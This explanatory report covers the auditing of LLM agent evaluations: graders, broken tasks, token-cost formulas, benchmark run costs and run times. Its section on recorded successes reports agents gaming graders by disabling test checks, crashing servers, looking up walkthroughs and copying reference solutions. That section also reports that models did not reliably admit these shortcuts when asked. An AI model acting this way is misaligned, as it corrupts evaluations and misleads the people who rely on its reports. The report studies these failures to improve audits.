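# Cost and run-time limits on exhaustive auditing of LLM agent evaluations

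## What an agent evaluation records and what an audit checks

An agent evaluation tests how well a language model completes a set of tasks using tools. The model might repair a program, book a flight on a mock website or search for a fact online. A program, a second model or a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and developers publish the share of successes as the model's score. An audit checks whether those marks really show what the model can and can't do. Auditing is slow and expensive because one attempt can take thousands of steps and an evaluation can include thousands of attempts, so most audits cover only part of the material.

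### One task from prompt to verdict

Suppose an online shop's program for adding up monthly sales wrongly counts refunds as sales. The agent's instruction is to correct the program and produce a file with the totals for March. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, which holds the program, the sales data and ordinary command-line tools.

A language model only produces text, so to open a file it must write a request for other software to carry out. This software, the *scaffold*, returns the result to the model. The scaffold includes the prompts, tools, memory, retry rules, and the loop that keeps the model going until it stops or reaches a limit. The model and scaffold together are the *agent*, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent. In the shop task, the agent lists the files, reads the program, finds and changes the line that adds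 the refunds, runs the program for March, and reports that it has finished. One attempt by one agent at one task is a *rollout*. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks, and a *full run* is one rollout by one agent on each of those tasks.

The *grader* then inspects the result. In this example, it is a short script that compares the figures in the totals file with a reference answer. In other evaluations, it may be a suite of software tests, a language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The grader's mark is the *verdict*, and the share of rollouts it marks as successes is the *solve rate*. The agent's own account of what it did should not affect the verdict. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent whose last message says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

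The saved record of all this is the *trajectory*, also commonly called a transcript, trace or log. It contains the model's outputs, the tool calls, the tool results and the final state. (A rollout is also called a trial.) In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that the record also include the grader's input, marking rules and decision, since grading is itself a source of error. They add that the starting instructions can be hard to reconstruct because some come from the benchmark, some from the scaffold and some from the model provider.

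### What can lie behind a recorded failure

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of a software-engineering benchmark, defines a valid task as one in which every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. If the shop task ends in a recorded failure, the reason could lie in any of four places.

An agent may fail a task through its own mistake, such as subtracting refunds twice and getting the March totals wrong. Anyone who reads a score as a measure of ability assumes that every failure is the agent's mistake.

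The grader may also have rejected a valid result, for example because the agent wrote 1204.5 and the script accepts only 1204.50. Anthropic reports that a grader on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, penalised "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 15% of the failure verdicts audited were wrong. It also describes an agent that correctly listed the five books a web task asked for and still received a failure.

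A *broken task* is one that no agent can solve as set because of a fault in its instructions, environment or reference answer. For example, the March data might be missing from the container. Dong and colleagues found a desktop task that required reporting the battery percentage of a virtual machine whose power-supply folder was empty. Tasks can also break after release, when a software package or web page they depend on changes. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this task drift in *Benchmarks as Software*.

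A broken task can be hard to distinguish from a bad grader. If the shop's instruction does not name a folder for the totals file and the script looks in only one, an auditor could blame either the instruction or the script. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that such mismatches can arise even when each part looks reasonable alone. Buchanan and colleagues avoid having to choose by using one label, instruction–verification mismatch, for both.

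The last possible cause is a fault in the scaffold or the infrastructure, such as a container running out of memory or a scaffold cutting off a command that needed another minute. Dan and colleagues traced 13 failures to two scaffolds that supplied a different version of a programming tool from the one the grader used. The agents rebuilt a component with their version, and the grader crashed on it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that a web-research benchmark and the scaffold gave agents contradictory instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if they found nothing, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and set a separate flag. Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the explanation counted as their answer. Such faults also tend to affect many rollouts at once, as Anthropic notes of machines with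 too little memory, so ten failures may provide only as much evidence as one.

Whether a scaffold fault should count against the agent depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. It should count for a customer buying the model and scaffold as one product, but not for a researcher who wants to know what the model can do.

### What can lie behind a recorded success

The grader may be lenient. If the script checks only that a totals file exists, the agent passes even if the totals are wrong. In one task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the tests covered only the error paths of a new storage layer, so a solution could pass with a read function that always returned "false" and a write function that did nothing.

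Another cause is a leaked answer. The shop's program might come with its full revision history, including the later revision in which a human programmer fixed the refunds. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their examples include models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges. Answers can also leak without any misconduct by the agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold in the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained benchmark tasks among its worked examples. They learned this from the trajectories, after they had paid for the runs, and had to drop the scaffold from their results.

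An agent can also take a shortcut, which satisfies the grader without doing the task. It could type the expected March totals into the file and leave the program unchanged. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming and report models that disabled the checks inside a test, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability. Shortcuts work only if the grader has a gap, but a lenient grader causes errors even when the agent takes no shortcut, because it also passes honest work that is incomplete. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested for shortcuts attempted them, and that the models did not reliably report them when asked.

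### Three kinds of audit work

An auditor can inspect the task and its grader, read trajectories, or run the agent again. Each settles different questions.

| Explanation of the verdict | Inspecting task and grader | Reading the trajectory | Running the agent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failed | Cannot confirm it | Confirms it if the mistake is visible | Shows whether the failure recurs |
| Grader rejected a valid result | Finds rules that would reject one | Confirms it for this rollout | Cannot exclude it, since the same grader errs again |
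| Broken task | Confirms many defects; a passing reference solution excludes an impossible task | Confirms it if the agent reached the defect | One legitimate success excludes it; more failures prove little |
| Scaffold or infrastructure fault | Finds limits too tight for the reference solution | Confirms it if the record holds the error | Tests whether the failure goes away with the fault |
| Lenient grader | Finds missing checks | Confirms it if the accepted work is visibly wrong | Cannot exclude it |
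| Leaked answer | Finds leaks in the task's own files | Confirms a visible lookup | Tests whether the success survives without access |
| Shortcut | Finds openings for one | Confirms a visible one | Tests whether the success survives once the opening is closed |

**Inspecting the task and grader** requires no agent, and its cost does not grow with the number of agents. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) call this static mode in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. A model reads the instruction, the environment files and the tests, and looks for conflicts. An auditor can also run the reference solution, the known correct answer that comes with many tasks. Buchanan and colleagues rely on that check to detect drift because their cheaper model auditors agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted. Dan and colleagues also check that an empty submission fails.

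A passing reference solution shows that a task can be solved, but not that it is graded fairly. Anthropic treats a solve rate of zero over many rollouts as most often the sign of a broken task. Yet in *ProbeAgent* (2026), a work on diagnosing agent failures, all nine audited environments that every tested agent had failed accepted their reference solutions. Universal failure is therefore a reason to inspect a task, not proof that it is broken. In SWE-Bench Pro, the instruction for one task was to fall back on the name of an application's folder, and two agent configurations reported "Sample.app". The hidden test accepted only "Sample", because the reference solution strips the ending, a step missing from the instruction. After Dan and colleagues added the missing rule, all five systems they compared solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done.

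**Reading trajectories** shows how a particular rollout reached its verdict. Wang and colleagues found that leaks during a run and changes in the environment showed up only in trajectories, while ambiguous task descriptions and leaked tests showed up mainly in static inspection. Dan and colleagues also found that the two methods caught different defects. Their inspection of task files flagged 161 tasks. A later audit, in which a model read fresh rollouts by four agent configurations, flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. An unfair test, for example, may stay hidden until an agent is good enough to submit sensible code and fails anyway. A trajectory in which the agent makes a serious mistake early therefore cannot show that the task is sound, because the agent never reached the point where such a defect would appear.

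What an audit can detect depends on what the record contains. Dong and colleagues had two models judge 150 failed rollouts on websites and desktop software, first with the screenshots and then without. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's judgements and 13 of the other's. The number of valid results recognised as wrongly rejected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. An auditor also can't tell from a trajectory that the model memorised an answer in training, because the record contains no lookup.

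**Running the agent again** shows whether a verdict repeats and, if the auditor changes one condition, whether that condition mattered. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims from trajectories without such an experiment. For example, an auditor can tell from a trajectory that the agent ran out of time, but not that it would have finished with more. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds whose scores differed by about 20 percentage points at the standard time limit. Most of that gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as long.

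The same method can test successes. According to Dan and colleagues, one model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of them again with GitHub blocked. Some of the 114 losses may be due to chance, since an agent seldom acts the same way twice. A separate repair of the benchmark, which they cite, helps to estimate how many. Closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, whereas chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction.

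A new rollout still does not exactly reproduce the conditions of the original. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name.

### Exhaustive and partial audits

An evaluation that runs *A* agents on *T* tasks, with *R* repeats of each task, produces *A* × *T* × *R* rollouts, each with a trajectory and a verdict. An *exhaustive audit* checks every task and every trajectory of every agent, with new runs where the records are insufficient. With ten agents, 100 tasks and five repeats, the auditor has only 100 tasks to inspect but 5,000 trajectories to read.

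A *partial audit* checks a chosen part of the table. Its *coverage* is the share of tasks, agents, task groups or failure types examined, and an audit can have complete coverage in one respect and none in another. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes "one exhaustive forensic pass" over all 263 final failures in one of its workflows. That pass covers every failure but gives no information about false successes. Manual audits of larger evaluations rarely cover even that much. CAISI judged it infeasible for people to review every transcript in its search for cheating, so it used model reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 rollouts, and their main analysis of agent behaviour, also done by a model, covered 1,634 transcripts.

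Which part to check depends on the audit's purpose. If the purpose is to rank agents, an error that lowers every score equally doesn't matter, because the order stays the same. Buchanan and colleagues re-evaluated 19 agents after repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but the order stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Closely ranked agents did change places, by up to three positions. An audit for ranking should therefore give all agents the same tasks and focus on where closely ranked agents differ.

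To estimate how often something fails, an auditor needs a random sample in which every rollout has a known chance of selection. The auditor also has to count missed failures, which lower the estimate, and false alarms, which raise it.

Random sampling is usually an inefficient way to find particular defects. To find flawed tasks in the airline part of TAU-bench, Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that fewer than 5% of rollouts solved and tasks on which the stronger agents did relatively worse. An auditor searching for rare and serious incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, may need only a handful of confirmed cases. False alarms are then easy to discard, and missing a case is the more serious mistake. The number of cases found this way does not give a rate for the whole evaluation. Hamin and Edelman label their figures for successful cheating as lower bounds.

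## How the cost of a full run adds up

When an auditor reruns an agent in full, most of the money usually goes to the company that provides the language model, which charges by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Tools, machines and grading cost extra, and on a few benchmarks they cost more than the model.

### The cost of one rollout

Suppose the agent needs 50 steps to repair the shop's sales program. The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so at each step the scaffold sends it the whole history again, including the instructions, the model's earlier answers and all the tool results. If the starting prompt has *b* tokens and each step adds *d* new ones, the first request contains *b* tokens, the second *b* + *d*, and the last of *n* requests *b* + *d*(*n* − 1). Over the whole rollout, the number of tokens the model receives is

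total input = *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens a step and 50 steps, the total is 1,475,000 tokens, although the final history is only 54,000 tokens long. At $5 per million tokens, this comes to about $7.40. A 100-step rollout would use 5,450,000 tokens, 3.7 times as many.

This re-sending is the main reason agents use so much more text than chatbots. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

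Providers lower the bill with a *cache*, which stores the work of processing the history so that it can be read back at a lower price. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for a cached token, according to its pricing documentation. In the shop example, the model reads 54,000 tokens for the first time and re-reads 1,421,000. If re-reading costs $0.50 per million tokens, the repeated text costs $0.71 and the new text $0.27, or about $1 in total. Neither this total nor the $7.40 includes the model's output or the extra charge for writing text to the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to cache text for five minutes and twice the input price to cache it for an hour. The five-minute option would add about 7 cents here.

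A slow tool can undo some of the saving. If the sales program took ten minutes to run just before the last step, the five-minute cache would expire, and the provider would charge about $0.33 instead of $0.03 for the earlier history.

Caching saves about as much on real bills as in the example. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of a company's programming agents, reports a saving of 88.6%, against 87% in the shop task. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues found in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) that cached reads made up 94.8% of the tokens in ten weeks of one engineer's work with a coding agent. The agent re-read about 260 tokens for each token it wrote. This was ordinary work rather than a benchmark, and sessions often covered many tasks. The average re-read per request rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last tenth.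 Every model's maximum input length limits this growth. Many scaffolds summarise the history when it comes near that limit, and the formula then overstates the total.

Caching makes each repeated token cheaper but doesn't change how the number of tokens grows. With the cache, the 100-step rollout costs $3.19, still more than three times as much as the 50-step one. Anything long that enters the history early is also expensive, because the scaffold re-sends it at every later step. For example, a 20,000-token log that a test program returns at step 5 adds about $0.54 to a $1 rollout.

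Which part of the bill is largest depends on the provider's prices. When Bai and colleagues broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs, cached reads were the largest item in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks. The discount on cached reads has since grown. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model current in November 2026, lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached reads, so a cached token costs a fortieth as much as a new input token. At those prices, the shop task's repeated text costs $0.28 and its new text $0.43. If the model wrote 300 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step, its output would cost $0.60, more than either.

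The remaining costs are for tools, machines, grading and staff time. A tool's results add tokens to the history, and some tools, such as commercial search services, also charge for each use. The container runs on a rented or owned computer. A short grading script like the shop's costs almost nothing, but using a model to grade long answers adds token charges. Published costs rarely include staff time, but Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before they built shared software for the task, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

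### What full runs have cost

The OpenHands Index is a public leaderboard that records the cost of running recent models in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for programming. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the index's costs as of June 2026. Each cost below is for one full run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
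| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs involving images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to the cost of a full run. Running Claude 5 on the 54 tasks of Commit0 cost almost as much as running it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, because each Commit0 task cost about $12.50, compared with $1.43 for SWE-bench Verified. The ranking of models by cost can also change between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on SWE-bench Multimodal.

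The broadest public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Kapoor and colleagues, who run the project, paid about $40,000 for its 21,730 rollouts, or $1.84 each, at September 2025 token prices. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, later gathered the costs of 242 HAL runs. The total was higher, about $46,000, because the leaderboard had grown. The costs cover only the fees paid to model providers.

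| Benchmark | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run | Range per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $0.08–32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $0.05–11.33 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.05–17.14 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.02–5.37 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | $0.00–9.62 |
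| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.00–0.90 |

Running one agent on all seven benchmarks would cost $790 at the median prices and $7,630 at the highest. The $2,829 for GAIA does not include any cache discount, so a similar run today might cost much less. The $163 median for SWE-bench covers only 50 of the full benchmark's 500 tasks, so it would be far too small a budget for all of them. At the same $3.26 a task, the full benchmark would cost $1,630, about twice the prices in the OpenHands Index. Neither figure is wrong, because the models, scaffolds and dates all differ.

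Longer tasks cost more. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The median run, a single rollout on this one task, cost $168, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). For $168, the models in the OpenHands Index could attempt about 100 software repairs.

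### Why the same benchmark costs one agent more than another

Model prices differ most visibly. When Kapoor and colleagues did their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10, a 150-fold difference. Ndzomga reports an even wider range of costs for SWE-bench tasks, from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 set to think at length.

The cost of a run depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, and models use different amounts on the same work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that every model solved, so harder problems alone don't explain it. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened and edited more files, and about half of Kimi-K2's file actions repeated an action on the same file.

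**The scaffold** determines how much text enters the history and how often the agent calls the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that on Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold solved 42% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold solved 40% for $1,577. They present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the model changed as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

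The same problem affects a larger comparison made with Exgentic, an open framework for evaluating agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that costs on identical tasks differed by up to 33-fold across $22,000 of Exgentic runs, and attributes the difference to the choice of scaffold. But the runs varied both the model and the scaffold, so the 33-fold figure also includes differences between models.

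*The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which publishes Exgentic's results, allows a cleaner comparison. Four of its five highest-ranked agents used Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds and cost an average of $3.78 to $8.54 a task, so the scaffold made a 2.3-fold difference in cost. The most expensive of the four also had the highest success rate, 73% against 62% for the cheapest. The fifth agent used the same scaffold as the cheapest of the four, but with Gemini 3 Pro. It also solved 62% of tasks, at $0.66 a task, so changing only the model made a 5.7-fold difference in cost. Costs may vary more among weaker agents further down the leaderboard.

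**Limits on steps or tokens** cap the cost of a run. Input grows with the square of the number of steps, so stopping the shop agent after 25 steps instead of 50 would cut its total input by 71%. AISI allowed each run on an earlier simulated network up to 100 million tokens. At the prices in the shop example, that much input would cost $50 if all of it came from the cache and $500 if none did. But an auditor who lowers the limit to save money is no longer checking the original result, since an agent may then fail only because it ran out of steps.

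**Reasoning effort** is a setting for how much reasoning text a model generates before it acts, and providers bill that text as output. Paying for more of it often brings no benefit. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the high setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Bai and colleagues found something similar without changing any setting, by running each agent four times on each task and ranking the runs by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which suggests that much of the extra money went on repeated work.

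Failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones, by 20% to 54% in the Exgentic results. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens on the 100 SWE-bench tasks that none of their models solved than on tasks that all the models solved, and Kimi-K2 used about two million more. They suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. Recorded failures are often what an auditor most wants to run again, and a budget based on the average cost of a rollout will be too small for that. Broken tasks may be among the most expensive, since an agent can keep trying until it reaches its limit.

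### When machines or grading cost more than the agent

In some benchmarks, agents must train models, which requires graphics processors (GPUs). In April 2026, Hugging Face used the published requirements of several such benchmarks to estimate their cost in dollars. It assumed $2.50 an hour for an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and $1.50 for the smaller A10.

In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 past machine-learning competitions and has a GPU for a day on each. The GPUs cost about $2,700 per full run, almost half of the total of about $5,500. The rest paid for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, and a cheaper model would reduce only that part. ResearchGym, in which agents try to improve on published research, limits the model to $10 of tokens per task. One agent's three attempts at all five tasks can use at most $150 of tokens. Hugging Face estimates the total at $540 to $1,260, so machines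 make up most of the cost whichever model the auditor chooses.

PaperBench shows that grading can cost more than running the agent. Its agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a model then checks their work against 8,316 criteria. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, the model fees were about $400 a paper, or $8,000 for the full run. The GPUs add only about $360 at Hugging Face's rates. Grading with o3-mini, a smaller model, cost $66 a paper, or $1,320 in all. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, which is about twice the cost of running the agent. These fees are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so totals at current prices would differ.

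An auditor who doubts PaperBench's grader would have to spend at least $1,320 to grade the saved work again, even without rerunning the agent. OpenAI offers a cheaper version that checks the code without executing it. Running and grading this version costs about $4,200, but it doesn't test whether the code reproduces a paper's results.

### Missing cost figures

Auditors can rarely look up what an earlier evaluation cost. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked eight papers that introduced well-known agent benchmarks and four that introduced older non-agent benchmarks. They gave each paper a separate score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the costs and the causes of failure. All eight agent papers scored 0 for costs, and the next-lowest average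 was 0.31, for causes of failure.

At least one of those zeros looks wrong. Hugging Face quotes the MLE-bench paper's figure for GPU time and gives token counts for a run, and under Moghadasi and Ghaderi's rules token counts are enough for full marks on cost. They had scored that paper from its abstract and code repository because they couldn't open a web version of the full text. One person scored all twelve papers, which is a small sample. The audit covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and newer leaderboards such as HAL and the OpenHands Index publish costs. Even so, it would be a serious gap if seven of eight prominent papers gave no usable cost figure.

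Without such figures, an auditor can't work out how much checking a budget will buy. Suppose the auditor has $5,000 to check results on a 500-task benchmark. That covers more than six full runs at $1.50 a task, but only 156 rollouts, less than a third of one run, at $32 a task. The auditor has to know the cost per task before deciding which tasks to include.

Cost can also limit how many tasks the original evaluators run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe "silent subsetting", in which a paper reports a score for a whole benchmark after running only some of its tasks, usually because the rest were too expensive. If the paper states neither the cost nor the number of tasks run, an auditor may pay for a full run and compare the result with a score from a different set of tasks.

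The cost of a full run is difficult to estimate in advance. Bai and colleagues found only a modest relationship between the tokens used on each SWE-bench task and experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need. They also asked the models to predict their own token use after inspecting the task. The predictions were generally too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. A trial on a handful of tasks gives a rough price, but it can miss the few tasks that account for much of the bill. The most expensive SWE-bench task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

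Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that every evaluation report its input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, running time and dollar cost at a stated rate. For agents, the report should also separate new input from cached input. Someone who knew only that the shop task used 1,475,000 input tokens couldn't tell whether it cost $1 or $7.40. Token counts also remain useful when prices change, as they often do. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

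Token counts can be incomplete because some agents hand parts of a task to helper agents, which make their own requests to the model. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main agent's log recorded only each helper's last request, missing about nine-tenths of the tokens the helpers used. An auditor who estimates the cost of a new run from saved logs should therefore check that the helpers' logs are included.

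## What determines how long a full run takes

An auditor who can pay for a full run may still have to wait days for the result. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting agents' scores from cheaper tests, puts the time needed to set up and run a single evaluation at hours or days. The wait depends on how long each rollout takes and how many can run at once.

### Where the time goes in one rollout

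Suppose the shop rollout takes 20 minutes. The container takes a minute to start. The model then answers 50 requests. If it takes two seconds to begin each answer and writes 300 tokens at 50 tokens a second, each answer takes eight seconds, and all 50 take just under seven minutes. Running the sales program and its tests takes another ten minutes. The agent spends a minute and a half waiting, for example after the provider refuses a request because too many have arrived at once. The grading script takes the last 30 seconds.

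A model can process many input tokens at once, but it writes its output one token at a time. Re-reading the history therefore adds a lot to the bill but little to the run time, while long reasoning adds to both. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens at each step instead of 300, writing its answers alone would take 52 minutes, and the whole rollout would take over an hour.

These proportions vary so much that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, doesn't publish how long agents take on its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time depends heavily on which company serves the model and on the exact agent set-up. An auditor therefore needs to time a few trial rollouts on the system that will do the full run.

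### Running tasks in parallel

Run one after another, 500 tasks of 20 minutes take 10,000 minutes, or about seven days. Most benchmarks allow tasks to run at the same time because no task depends on another's result. If *W* workers each handle one rollout at a time, then

elapsed time ≥ the larger of (longest rollout) and (total rollout time ÷ *W*)

With 50 workers, the 500 tasks take at least 200 minutes (3.3 hours). With 500 workers, they take at least 20 minutes, and adding more workers doesn't help. The steps inside a rollout have to run in order, since the agent can't choose its next command until it sees the result of the last one.

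A single slow task can therefore hold up the whole run. If one of the 500 tasks takes six hours, the run takes at least six hours, even though fifty workers could get through the total work in about three and a half. It takes nine if the slow task starts last, after the other workers have nearly finished. Starting with the tasks most likely to be slow avoids most of that delay. Even in a bad order, the run can't take longer than the sum of the two quantities in the formula if free workers always take the next task at once. All the workers are then busy until the last task starts, so it must start within the total rollout time divided by *W*.

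An evaluation can take much longer than this calculation suggests. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 rollouts, which it estimates should take about a day. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because some rollouts have to start again when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and reviewers then check suspected shortcuts by hand. Doubling the number of workers would save half a day at most.

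### What limits the number of workers

Model providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, which sets another lower bound:

elapsed time ≥ total tokens ÷ permitted tokens per minute

The 500 shop rollouts send the model about 740 million input tokens. Under an assumed limit of two million tokens a minute, they need at least 6.1 hours, however many workers the auditor rents. Each rollout uses about 74,000 tokens a minute, so the limit supports only 27 at once, and the other 23 of 50 workers would not shorten the run. If the provider didn't count cached text toward the limit, the remaining 27 million tokens would need at least 14 minutes.

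Spending limits can restrict runs even more. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier, and that larger runs needed special approval. They estimated that evaluating Claude Opus 4.1 on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web would cost $20,000, and dropped the evaluation because they lacked the budget. Under the default limit, it would have taken four months.

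Running too close to a rate limit can also corrupt the results. If a scaffold neither retries a refused request nor reports the error, the rollout ends without an answer and the grader records a failure. Kapoor and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Adding workers to finish sooner may therefore create the kind of false failures that the audit is meant to find.

The supply of machines can also limit how many rollouts run at once. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave each agent 36 virtual processors, 440 gigabytes of memory, about four terabytes of disk and a GPU. Running all 75 of the benchmark's competitions at once would take 75 such machines, with a total of 33 terabytes of memory. Cloud companies cap how many GPUs a customer may rent, and putting several agents on one machine is risky because one agent's mistake could end the others' rollouts as well.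 Some of the agents in *MLE-bench* ran commands that overloaded the memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run early.

Adding machines is easier than copying the live websites that agents use. Fifty agents searching the same site from one network can look like an attack, and the site may respond with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. Dong and colleagues judged 5 of 23 failures on the web benchmark AssistantBench to be broken tasks, which they connect with CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. In one, the agent got an error on DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA on Google. Their audit doesn't show whether running agents in parallel caused any of these blocks, but doing so would make them more likely. Agents can also interfere with each other if they edit the same account or if one buys the last item in stock.

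Benchmark designers can avoid both problems by hosting their own copies of websites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, supplies 31 such services, including email, banking and team chat. An auditor can give each rollout a fresh copy, but this uses more memory and makes start-up longer.

### What HAL had to build

Running a single agent benchmark one task at a time can take weeks, according to Kapoor and colleagues. For HAL, they cut this to hours by spreading the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines on Microsoft Azure. They found no existing software that could manage this, so they wrote their own, which they describe as a significant engineering project.

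Their program creates a separate machine for each task, copies in the files, starts the agent and stops it if it exceeds the time limit. It then copies back the logs and deletes the machine to stop the rental charges. It also caps the number of tasks running at once and assigns GPUs only to tasks that need them. The team also had to fix other people's software. One bug in the library that recorded their model calls took months to resolve, even though they were in direct contact with its engineers. The program is open source, so later auditors can reuse it, but they still need the machines and high enough rate limits.

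Running tasks in parallel made HAL's timing data unreliable. The recorded time for a task includes delays from starting machines, network traffic, busy servers and rate-limit errors, which would be different for someone using the agent alone. Kapoor and colleagues say that reliable timings would require running the tasks one at a time, which would take weeks instead of hours. They plan to time only a small sample this way.

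Those delays can change the results as well as the run time. If the benchmark stops agents after a fixed time, an agent on an overloaded system can take fewer steps, and some successes may become failures. Counting only the time the agent spent working would avoid this, but the re-run would no longer apply the original time limit.

### Benchmarks with a fixed clock

In some benchmarks the time limit is part of the task, and a faster model doesn't finish sooner. MLE-bench allows an agent 24 hours for each of its 75 competitions, which Chan and colleagues add up to 1,800 GPU-hours. RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research engineering, has seven environments with a limit of eight hours each. They use between one and six H100 GPUs, so Hugging Face puts one pass at 56 to 336 GPU-hours. It also gives the time allowances for PaperBench and ResearchGym. If every agent uses its full allowance, one pass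 takes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time per task | All in series | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 | 24 hours | 75 days | 24 hours |
| PaperBench | 20 | 12 hours | 10 days | 12 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | 2.3 days | 8 hours |
| ResearchGym | 5 | 12–24 hours | 2.5–5 days | 12–24 hours |

Agents don't always use all the time they are allowed. Chan and colleagues found that two general-purpose scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to keep improving their solutions for the full 24 hours. A third, AIDE, kept prompting the model until the time ran out or it had produced 500 candidate solutions. An auditor re-running an unfamiliar agent still has to reserve the full 1,800 GPU-hours.

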